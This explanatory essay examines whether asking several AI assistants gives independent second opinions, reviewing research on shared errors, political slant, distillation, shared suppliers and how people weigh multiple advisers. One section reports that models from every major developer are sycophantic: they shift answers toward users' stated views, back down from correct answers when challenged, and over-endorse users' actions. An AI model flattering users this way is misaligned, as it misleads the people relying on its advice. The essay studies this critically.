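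The random baseline is too low, however. Exam writers include wrong options that look right, so even unrelated test-takers tend to choose the same ones. If 70% of mistaken answers to a four-option question go to one wrong option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, two unrelated models that are both wrong will give the same answer 54% of the time, not 33%. The measure also doesn't help the patient choosing between surgery and exercise. With only two options, two assistants that are both wrong always agree, so she needs to know how often both are wrong.

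The models in this study are also well over a year old. Newer tests are smaller but have had similar results. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 67% to 71% of the time, compared with the 31% to 38% expected by chance. The samples were small, and the excess was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance on all three sets of factual statements tested.

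The most recent models appear in *FinGREAT* (2026), which tests how well 44 models classify passages of financial text. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from rival developers, each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of these were the same for both. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared two or three. A user who got a wrong answer from one would therefore have got a wrong answer from the other about three times in four. Their errors overlapped about as much as those of the two best Qwen models, which both come from Alibaba. But only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models, so for each of the other 25 shared errors, at least one model was right. Ambiguous passages may explain some of the overlap.

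### When every model is wrong

A service that picks one model's answer can't be right when all of its models are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on 200 hard multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 85% correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97%, so when the best model failed, another usually had the right answer. But voting did not reliably find that answer. Across all possible groups of three, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted the stronger one.

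Chen then gave 330 open-ended mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%. Every model seems to fail on a small core of problems, and comparing models two at a time tends to underestimate the size of that core.

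Whether the questions listed answer options made a large difference. In a set of graduate science questions with four options, there was no question that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked 79 of the same questions in open form, every model failed on 10 of them. Luck explains part of this, since among dozens of models guessing from four options, at least one will usually guess right. But people rarely give an assistant a list of options. If the patient asks "what should I do about my knee?", her question is closer to the open form than if she asks whether to choose surgery or exercise.

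Some of these joint failures may be faults in the answer key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. In two, the answer was right but in a different format. The paper attributes the other four to shared misconceptions, but in one of those the models gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram. That looks to me more like an unclear question than a misconception.

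If the patient picks a second assistant from another family of models, she may gain less than she expects. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs of models on the same true and false claims, using 15 models from five families. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted a false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher in mixed pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

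The reason is that joint errors depend on how often each model errs as well as on how closely their errors are related. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept a given false claim is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the second model in the less correlated pair accepts 25% of false claims, that share rises back to 9.5%.

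### Forecasts and the outcome they share

The voter deciding on the bus tax needs predictions, such as how many people will ride. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. These correlations hardly changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

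This conclusion is too strong, because both errors in each pair are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated mistakes. Half of the events happen, each forecaster always says either 80% or 20%, and each is on the right side 80% of the time. Both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, by 0.2 or 0.8 in either case. The errors therefore always point in the same direction, and their correlation is 0.64 even though the forecasters share nothing except the question. If they say 75% or 25% and are right 75% of the time, the correlation is 0.75.

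These invented forecasters are about as accurate as Spiro's three models. Their Brier scores, or average squared errors, are 0.16 and 0.19, and the models' range from 0.16 to 0.18. But the models were overconfident, which lowers the baseline. Forecasters who say 90% or 10% but are right 80% of the time would have an error correlation of only 0.40. So the shared outcome could account for half of the reported correlation or nearly all of it. A better test would be whether the models' forecasts still rise and fall together among events that happened, and separately among events that didn't. Spiro doesn't report this. The same problem affects a third dataset from Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated job applicants' résumés and each error was the model's rating minus a person's.

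If the voter averages two forecasts, a high correlation between them means he will gain little, whatever the cause. But if two assistants both forecast 80%, their agreement should raise his confidence much more if their mistakes are unrelated than if they tend to make the same ones.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. The models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.943, and averaging them gained little. The correlation compares the forecasts themselves, so shared outcomes do not inflate it. But any two people who follow football would mostly agree on the favourites, and the correlation does not separate that shared knowledge from shared mistakes.

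*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It sorted 70 forecasters, each a particular model with a particular prompt and set of information, into 16 groups, some of them overlapping, according to the questions they had in common. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined using weights learned from earlier data, matched or beat the strongest forecaster. This would be impossible if every model made the same errors. But there were 1,121 pairs to choose from, and the voter has no record from which to learn the weights. Adding more models did not consistently help.

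The evidence is less encouraging for rough estimates of quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, so 30 models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimators. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, and mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation. These were small models, so the figure may not hold for the assistants most people use.

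Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved slightly toward the models' later forecasts. They also moved toward the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' separate influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The later community forecasts dated from February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT for long, and the model forecasts came from systems that were not yet available. Across five topics, people's biases resembled the models' before the launch (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). With only five topics, that change could easily be due to chance. If the earlier resemblance is real, the models may have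 learned some of their biases from people, in which case an assistant could confirm a mistake that a voter was already making.

### The river of time

Many requests have no right answer, so researchers compare the content of the replies. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 replies per model to each request, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They scored how similar two replies were using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Replies from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

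Jiang and colleagues note that random pairs of replies have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but that this is not a matched baseline because random pairs usually answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, made up of pairs of replies that answer the same request but express different ideas. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as strong convergence. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

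Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. They found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, so a user who wants fresh ideas may get some from the assistant she already has.

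Neither study collected human answers for comparison, but Kim and colleagues cite one that did. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that models' replies to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's replies did.

Assistants that write differently may still make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers. In their main analysis, pairs whose open-ended answers differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers on exams as other pairs. A different measure, based on how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, modestly predicted shared errors. Groups of five models chosen with this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman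 and Markou suggest that the gain was modest partly because there was so little diversity among the models.

### Politics and moral judgment

For the voter's question, the concern is whether each assistant's answer reflects its maker's politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had models from several parts of the world describe thousands of political figures and measured how favourable each description was. The results varied with the region a model came from and, for the same model, with the language used. American models also differed from one another, mainly over progressive values. The method can't show that these differences come from the creators' ideology, as the title claims, since a model may reflect the texts it learned from without anybody at the company having intended it.

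Within the United States, companies' models seem to differ more in the degree of their political slant than in its direction. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 2.49 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues. The models' biases were very similar, and on the issues where a comparison was possible, all ten were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models by eight companies. People from both parties saw a leftward slant in most of the models, with the most in OpenAI's and much less in Google's. These judgments measure perceived slant, which may differ from actual slant.

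These studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since changed how their assistants handle politics. If the pattern still holds, two American assistants may give the voter stronger and weaker versions of the same leaning. A Chinese model might differ more, but a different view of world leaders won't help him much in deciding on a local bus tax.

The models seem to disagree more on personal moral questions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models more than 10,000 accounts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged fairly consistently when asked again, but the models often disagreed about who was to blame. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with her sister could therefore learn from a second assistant that the first one's verdict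 was open to dispute.

Assistants from different developers agree on some questions of interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what the student was having trouble with in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human readers. A teacher who compared the three models would have seen them mostly agree and had no sign that experienced people read the student differently.

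### Does every assistant flatter?

The two best-known comparisons found sycophancy in every developer's models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tended to shift their answers toward the user's stated views, praise a text more when the user said they liked it, and back down from correct answers when challenged. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On average, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The amount varied between models, and newer ones may flatter less or more.

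This creates an error that assistants share and that is unrelated to the question's difficulty. If the patient tells two assistants that she is terrified of surgery, both may recommend exercise because of what she said. She would take their agreement as confirmation, although her own message partly caused it.

### Too much agreement compared with what?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a more general objection to studies of shared error. To say that models agree too much, a researcher has to decide how much agreement to expect from independent models, and simple baselines ignore that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two assistants are each right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each, so both assistants are 70% accurate overall. Even if their mistakes on each question are unrelated, both will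 be wrong on about 15% of questions. A researcher who knew only their overall accuracy would expect 9% and might conclude that the assistants agree too much.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two exam datasets with a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. This doesn't prove that the models were independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method counts the questions in it as hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated to one another, and the excess agreement appeared only after the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of agreement, some baseline is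 flexible enough to account for it.

They leave the HELM result undecided. They conclude that some monoculture is real in the Hugging Face data, which include many more open models. Those models cluster by developer and model family, and differences in subject knowledge do not explain the clusters.

The objection undermines any claim that rests on the gap between 42% and 13% or between 60% and 33%. It weakens the comparison between companies less, since pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies faced the same questions. Its effect on the finding that accurate models share more errors falls between these two. A model that gets all the straightforward questions right will tend to make its remaining mistakes on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key, and other good models will fail on those too.

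Joint failures can be counted without a baseline. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 27 passages, and whatever the reason, a person who consulted only those two would have had no right answer to choose on any of them. The reason matters more for policy. If the passages were simply hard, another developer's model might well fail on them too, but if the two models failed because their companies trained them in similar ways, a model trained differently might do better.

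### Which questions reward a second opinion?

A second assistant is most likely to help with questions that the first may have gotten wrong but other good models can answer correctly. Chen's hard multiple-choice questions were often like this. The patient can make her own question more like them by naming the options she knows about and asking each assistant to compare them, though she should also ask what she has left out. A second assistant can also help with personal moral questions, because the models often disagree on them and seeing that is useful even if no answer is correct. On political subjects that countries see differently, an assistant from another country may add more than a second American one.

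A second assistant is less likely to help when a common belief or convention leads everyone to the same wrong answer, as seems to have happened with some of the problems in *LLMs as a Jury*. It is also doubtful that a second assistant helps with rough numerical estimates, at least with small models. Two American assistants may lean the same way on how to weigh bus riders against shoppers, so their agreement on that question should count for little with the voter.

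The assistants' stated confidence is a poor guide to which kind of question a user has. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares models from seven providers that scored the same texts on 13 measures and stated how confident they were. The models gave a confidence of exactly 0.80 for about 30% of all scores, and a model's confidence had almost no relation to how far its score was from the others' consensus. The patient can avoid one source of false agreement by describing her knee to the second assistant without mentioning her fear of surgery or what the first assistant recommended.

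## What would make two assistants independent?

Two assistants from rival companies can still give the patient the same bad advice about her knee, just as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra misclassified mostly the same financial passages. Conversely, one company could train two models on separate data, and each might catch some of the other's mistakes.

Separate ownership protects the patient's ability to leave a provider, but comparing answers helps her only if the assistants' judgments are also separate. Some ties between assistants can make it harder for her to leave, some can make comparing answers less useful, and a few can do both.

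### Owners, suppliers and borrowed models

An investor with stakes in two developers could press both to favour its products or play down its failings. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm when it agreed, in November 2025, to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. There is no public sign that Microsoft has used either stake to influence the assistants' answers, and a minority investor may have no say over training. An outsider could check for such influence by asking ChatGPT and Claude to compare Microsoft's products with competing ones, then asking assistants from developers in which Microsoft has no stake to do the same.

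Developers also share suppliers. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, found that competition between model developers had become stronger than they had expected in 2024, while the market for computing power stayed concentrated. Nvidia had 80% to 92% of the market for AI chips, depending on the segment, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of the cloud market in mid-2025. Chips don't influence the advice a model gives, so this tie mainly threatens access. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, so neither could serve as a backup for the other. Anyone can detect this kind of tie by logging when each assistant fails. A log would not show whether a cloud company had influenced a developer's model by threatening to withdraw service.

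Two brands of assistant are least independent when they run the same model. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. A person who asks Siri and then Gemini may get answers that differ in style but share the same gaps in knowledge. Other companies might not disclose such an arrangement, and asking an assistant which model it runs is unreliable. Matching wrong answers are better evidence. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds image processing to the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The unexplained pair from Google and Writer matched even more often. That would justify asking both companies whether they have an undisclosed licence, though it doesn't prove that they do.

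### Data, copying and feedback

Models that learn from the same texts can learn the same mistakes. According to two June 2025 rulings by federal judges in California, in copyright suits against Anthropic and Meta, both companies downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. If a manual in such a collection overstates the benefits of surgery for a worn knee, models from both companies could repeat the claim, although the rulings don't show which books shaped the assistants now on sale. Exclusive deals with publishers would make developers' training texts differ more, but Küsters and Kullas worry that the cost would shut out smaller developers.

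One way to check whether two models share training data is to ask both to continue the same obscure passage. If both complete it correctly, both probably trained on it. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. But models memorise only part of their training data, so the test can miss a great deal of overlap. The EU's AI Act also obliges developers to publish summaries of their training sources, which an investigator can use as a starting point.

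Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, links assistants more directly. The student can pick up the teacher's factual errors and its habits of emphasis, such as mentioning surgery first in every answer about knees. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic made a further accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). OpenAI made a similar charge against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These accusations come from competitors, and even if they are true, they don't show how much of Claude or GPT survives in the students.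 But they do weaken the idea that a Chinese assistant automatically gives an American user an outside view.

A student model may also pick up preferences that nobody can see in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write plain sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when both models started from the same base model. When developers use different base models, errors and slants in the visible text are the larger concern.

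Researchers have begun to build tests for distillation. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's written reasoning and one only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which set it resembled. At a significance level of 2%, the test identified all the distilled suspects, but these were small models in a preliminary study. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) but neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. Outsiders can therefore use it only on models that anyone can download.

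Developers then refine their models with feedback from people or from other models. If the same contractor supplies raters to two developers and tells them to reward a confident, agreeable tone, both assistants will drift toward that tone. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, worked for several competing developers until Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, after which Google and OpenAI moved to end their work with it. Two developers may also use the same model as a judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If two developers trained their assistants with that judge, both would be rewarding its mistakes. An outsider can look for shared feedback by asking both assistants the same question with the same opinion added, and measuring whether they shift toward that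 opinion by similar amounts, but only the developers can confirm which raters or judges they used.

### Search results, advertisers and governments

Assistants that search the web can repeat the same page even if their training had nothing in common. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described posting an invented article on his own website that ranked him as a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim, but Claude did not. Planting an invented claim is a good test because it can reach two assistants only through a shared source. Researchers can also check for shared sources without publishing anything false, by comparing the pages that the assistants cite and asking again with web search turned off.

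Advertising could tilt two assistants the same way without any contact between their makers. If both sell advertising to clinics that perform knee surgery, both have a reason to please those clinics. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that they would not affect answers. An outsider can compare the answers that paying and non-paying users receive about advertised products, and repeat the comparison as advertisers change. Funding raises a similar concern in medical research. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Differences in which drugs each group chose to study may explain part of that gap.

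A government can influence every developer in its territory at once. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". People disagree about whether the order will make answers fairer or more slanted, but it gives all American developers who want federal contracts a reason to change their models in the same direction. The voter in the bus tax example would struggle to notice this by comparing ChatGPT with Claude. Researchers could ask American and foreign models the same political questions before and after such an order. If only the American models shifted in the same direction, that would suggest pressure, or at least a shared response to the same politics.

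### The user's own part

The way the patient consults two independent assistants can make their answers dependent. Asking both a leading question, such as "Isn't surgery a bit drastic at my age?", has the same effect as telling both that she fears surgery. She can test for this by opening a new chat and asking the question the other way round, because if the recommendation flips, it came from her wording.

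A stored profile does the same thing less visibly. Many assistants keep notes about their users, and in early 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for bringing them to Claude from another assistant. If the old assistant wrongly recorded that she had ruled out an operation, the new one starts with the same error. Küsters and Kullas discuss a proposal to make large providers give users full exports of their conversations. These exports would make it easier to leave, but they would also make second opinions less independent unless people could consult the new assistant without the old file.

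If she pastes the first answer into the second assistant and asks "Do you agree?", the second assistant may spot a mistake, since reviewing an argument can be easier than producing one. But it now works from the first assistant's choice of topics, and may never mention exercise if the first answer didn't. She learns more by collecting both answers separately before asking each assistant to criticise the other's.

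### Does a follower add evidence?

Suppose both of the patient's assistants recommend surgery, and she learns that the developer of the second trained it on the outputs of the first. Philosophers have long debated how much the second recommendation would be worth if the advisers were human.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, yet a thousand of them add nothing to his word. To prove this, Goldman considers an adviser X who accepts some claim H and a second adviser Y who agrees. The value of Y's agreement depends on this ratio:

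P(Y accepts H | X accepts H and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H and H is false)

The listener multiplies her odds on H by the ratio. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the listener's odds don't change. They also don't change if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

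If the first assistant is right 80% of the time, the odds that its recommendation to the patient is correct are 4 to 1. If a second assistant endorses 90% of the first one's correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its agreement leaves those odds unchanged. If it endorses 90% of the correct answers but only 45% of the wrong ones, its agreement doubles the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. So Goldman does not require complete independence. The second adviser may even start from the first one's reasoning, provided she would catch some of the first one's errors.

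Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind this argument. He argues, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, that even a pure follower can add evidence if she is good at choosing whom to follow. People who repeat a weather forecast may be bad forecasters but "good judges of forecasters". Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013, which Barnett (2019) sets out in *Belief Dependence*. She distinguishes parroting a source from relying on it while assessing it and watching for reasons to doubt it. On her view, a belief that rests entirely on someone else's can still add support if its holder relied on that person critically.

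Barnett defends a version of the older view with an example about judging the sex of a chicken. Dawn judges by its head movements, and millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone is rational and applies their method correctly. Dawn says the chicken is female and everyone else says it is male. The millions should not outweigh Dawn, because anyone who knows one strut-watcher's verdict can predict the rest. Barnett concludes that when we could have predicted with certainty that people would agree, their shared opinion counts only once.

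Much of this dispute depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose the patient cannot tell whether her first assistant is a good one, right 90% of the time, or a mediocre one, right 60% of the time. If the two are equally likely, she should give its answer a 75% chance of being right. She then learns that another developer tested it and chose it as a teacher, which happens to 80% of good assistants and 20% of mediocre ones. This raises the chance that her assistant is a good one to 80%, and the chance that its answer is right to 84%. Coady is correct that a follower's choice can be informative, and the case also meets Goldman's condition, since approval is more likely where the answer is right. But she gains this information only once. If the student then merely repeats the teacher's advice about her knee, it adds nothing, and another student whose developer chose the same teacher from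 the same public ranking adds little.

In distillation, too, a developer can act like Lackey's critical follower by filtering the teacher's outputs before training the student on them, for example by discarding code that fails its tests. The student may then avoid some of the teacher's programming errors. Filtering helps less with advice about knees, because most of it can't be checked against known answers. But the student has usually learned from much other text as well, and may disagree with its teacher for that reason.

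An auditor can measure whether a student model repeats its teacher's mistakes by asking both models questions with known answers. She compares how often the student repeats the teacher's answer when the teacher is right and when it is wrong. A student that repeats 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones is a useful second adviser, even though it learned from the teacher. Tests like Chen and Du's detect copying, but they don't measure whether the student would have caught a mistake.

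### Difference for its own sake

If exercise works better and both assistants recommend it for that reason, the patient wants them to agree. A regulator who scored independence by how often assistants disagree would penalise accuracy, and developers could score well without helping anyone.

For example, suppose two assistants are exact copies, each right on 90% of questions with two options. The second assistant's developer then reverses a random fifth of its answers. The assistants now disagree 20% of the time, and the second one's accuracy drops from 90% to 74%. The patient learns nothing from comparing them, because the first assistant is right 90% of the time whether or not the second agrees with it. The altered copy is Goldman's non-discriminating reflector with a following rate of 80%. The share of questions that both get wrong also falls, from 10% to 8%, so a regulator who counted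 only joint errors would also mistake the change for greater independence.

Differences between assistants are useful when they come from different evidence. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far a developer, or several developers with the same data, can reduce joint errors without collecting more data. It considers yes-or-no classification, such as deciding whether a loan applicant will repay. A training procedure produces k models from one dataset, and the paper studies the chance that all k are wrong about a particular case. If each model had its own dataset and a probability q of being wrong about that case, this chance would be q^k. For three models with q at 10%, that is one in a thousand.

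When models share a dataset, whether they fail together depends on why they fail. Sometimes the dataset contains no similar case. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a condition that reverses the usual advice about knees. A random dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with the condition, and every model trained on it may then fail such a patient. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method avoids this. Reducing the chance of joint failure to γ can require a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ). In this example, the chance of missing the condition falls below 1% with about 4,600 patients and below 0.01% with about 9,200. Training more models on the original 1,000 patients would not supply the missing information.

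In other cases the data are adequate and the failure comes from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Fresh runs on the same data can then succeed where one run failed. The theorem here concerns procedures that are "pointwise replicable". If we fix the procedure's random choices and train it on two different samples, its answers about any given case must match with probability at least 1 − ρ. When q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets:

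chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 10%, ρ at 1% and three models, joint failure is at most 2.7% for at least nine datasets in ten. Stability produces variety because, if the choice of data hardly affects the answer, most of the remaining error must come from the random choices, which change with each run.

Replicable procedures need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to divide the data between models. Drawing on earlier work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, they show that two models trained on separate halves can have a better guarantee against failing together than two copies of one model trained on everything. Each model is weaker for having less data, so this method also gives up some accuracy to make the models different. Unlike the random reversals, it gives each model data that the other lacks. The guarantee assumes that some rule of the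 kind being learned fits the data perfectly. The theorems don't cover written answers or models that share a pretrained base, so the patient can't use them to judge how far to trust two chatbots. They do give a regulator a reason to ask what data the models were trained on before counting how many brands there are.

### Separate records and known origins

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes rules for scientific review by AI agents. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. The institution would record each assessment before the reviewers saw one another's, and would note which model produced it so that people could spot correlated errors. Törnberg presents these rules as hypotheses to test, and there are no results yet for ordinary users of assistants.

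The proposal's separate records stop one assistant from influencing another when a user asks a question, but they don't correct errors that both learned in training. The proposed disclosure helps people find those errors but doesn't remove them. Developers will object that their data sources and contractors are trade secrets. This is a fair reason to give the details to an auditor in confidence and publish only the main relationships, such as a licensed base model or a known teacher model.

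A user with an important question could do the following:

- Find out which company trained the model behind each assistant.
- Ask both the same neutral question in new chats, with stored memory off, before reading either answer.
- Open the sources, and count two answers that rest on the same page as one.
- Show each assistant the other's answer afterwards and ask what is wrong or missing.

A regulator could check more:

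- Who owns, supplies and licenses each model, and did its developer train it on another model's outputs?
- On new questions with known answers, how accurate is each assistant, and how often is the second right when the first is wrong?
- Do the test questions include rare cases that shared data might lack?
- Do answers to a fixed set of questions shift together after a new investment, advertising deal or government order?
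- Can the companies explain any pair of models whose wrong answers match unusually often?

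## What happens to people's judgment when several AI advisers speak?

Suppose the patient asks three assistants her neutral question about her knee in separate chats. Two recommend surgery and one recommends exercise. Even if the three are fully independent, the benefit to her depends on how she uses their answers. Psychologists study this with a standard method called the judge–advisor system.

The participant first answers a question alone, then sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can tell good changes of mind from bad ones. Sticking with a wrong answer when the adviser is right is underreliance, and switching from a right answer to the adviser's wrong one is overreliance. Without the first answer, the researchers couldn't tell whether someone who agreed with a wrong adviser had given up a correct answer or never had one.

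### One, three or five advisers

Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba of the University of Tokyo used this design in *More Isn't Always Better*, with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three tasks. Some judged from a short profile whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year. Others judged whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and the rest judged whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. Before getting any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average.

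In the main study, 260 participants each had one, three or five advisers throughout. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that reaches a verdict by checking one feature of the profile after another. GPT-4o turned the three features that mattered most into a short written explanation. The researchers picked trees that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), but the cases they got wrong varied from tree to tree. Participants saw the advisers one at a time and had to tick the features each had stressed, which made the explanations hard to skip.

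Participants with three advisers were more accurate than those with one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Participants with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task, though the difference on the dating task was close to significant. The gains from three advisers were modest. On the dating task, someone who copied one adviser every time would have scored 70%, more than the typical participant with three.

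Close votes seem to be one reason why five advisers added no further benefit. When the five split four to one, people's final answers were more accurate than their first ones on every task. When they split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and on the income task people's confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion. Close votes may also have been weak evidence, since a three-to-two majority among equally good, independent advisers is no more likely to be right than one of them.

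### How a unanimous panel defeats a correct answer

In the income task, people who started with the correct answer kept it 60% of the time when two of their three advisers were wrong, but only 21% of the time when all three were wrong. The task had only two possible answers, so when two advisers were wrong, the third agreed with the person.

The table suggests that a dissenting adviser did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, as it should have if it had made them think harder. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The first figure in each cell is how often people switched to the advised answer when the adviser or the majority was right, and the second is how often they switched when it was wrong.

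| Task | One adviser | Three advisers, unanimous | Three advisers, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% / 51% | 90% / 79% | 46% / 40% |
| Reoffending | 36% / 27% | 54% / 58% | 31% / 25% |
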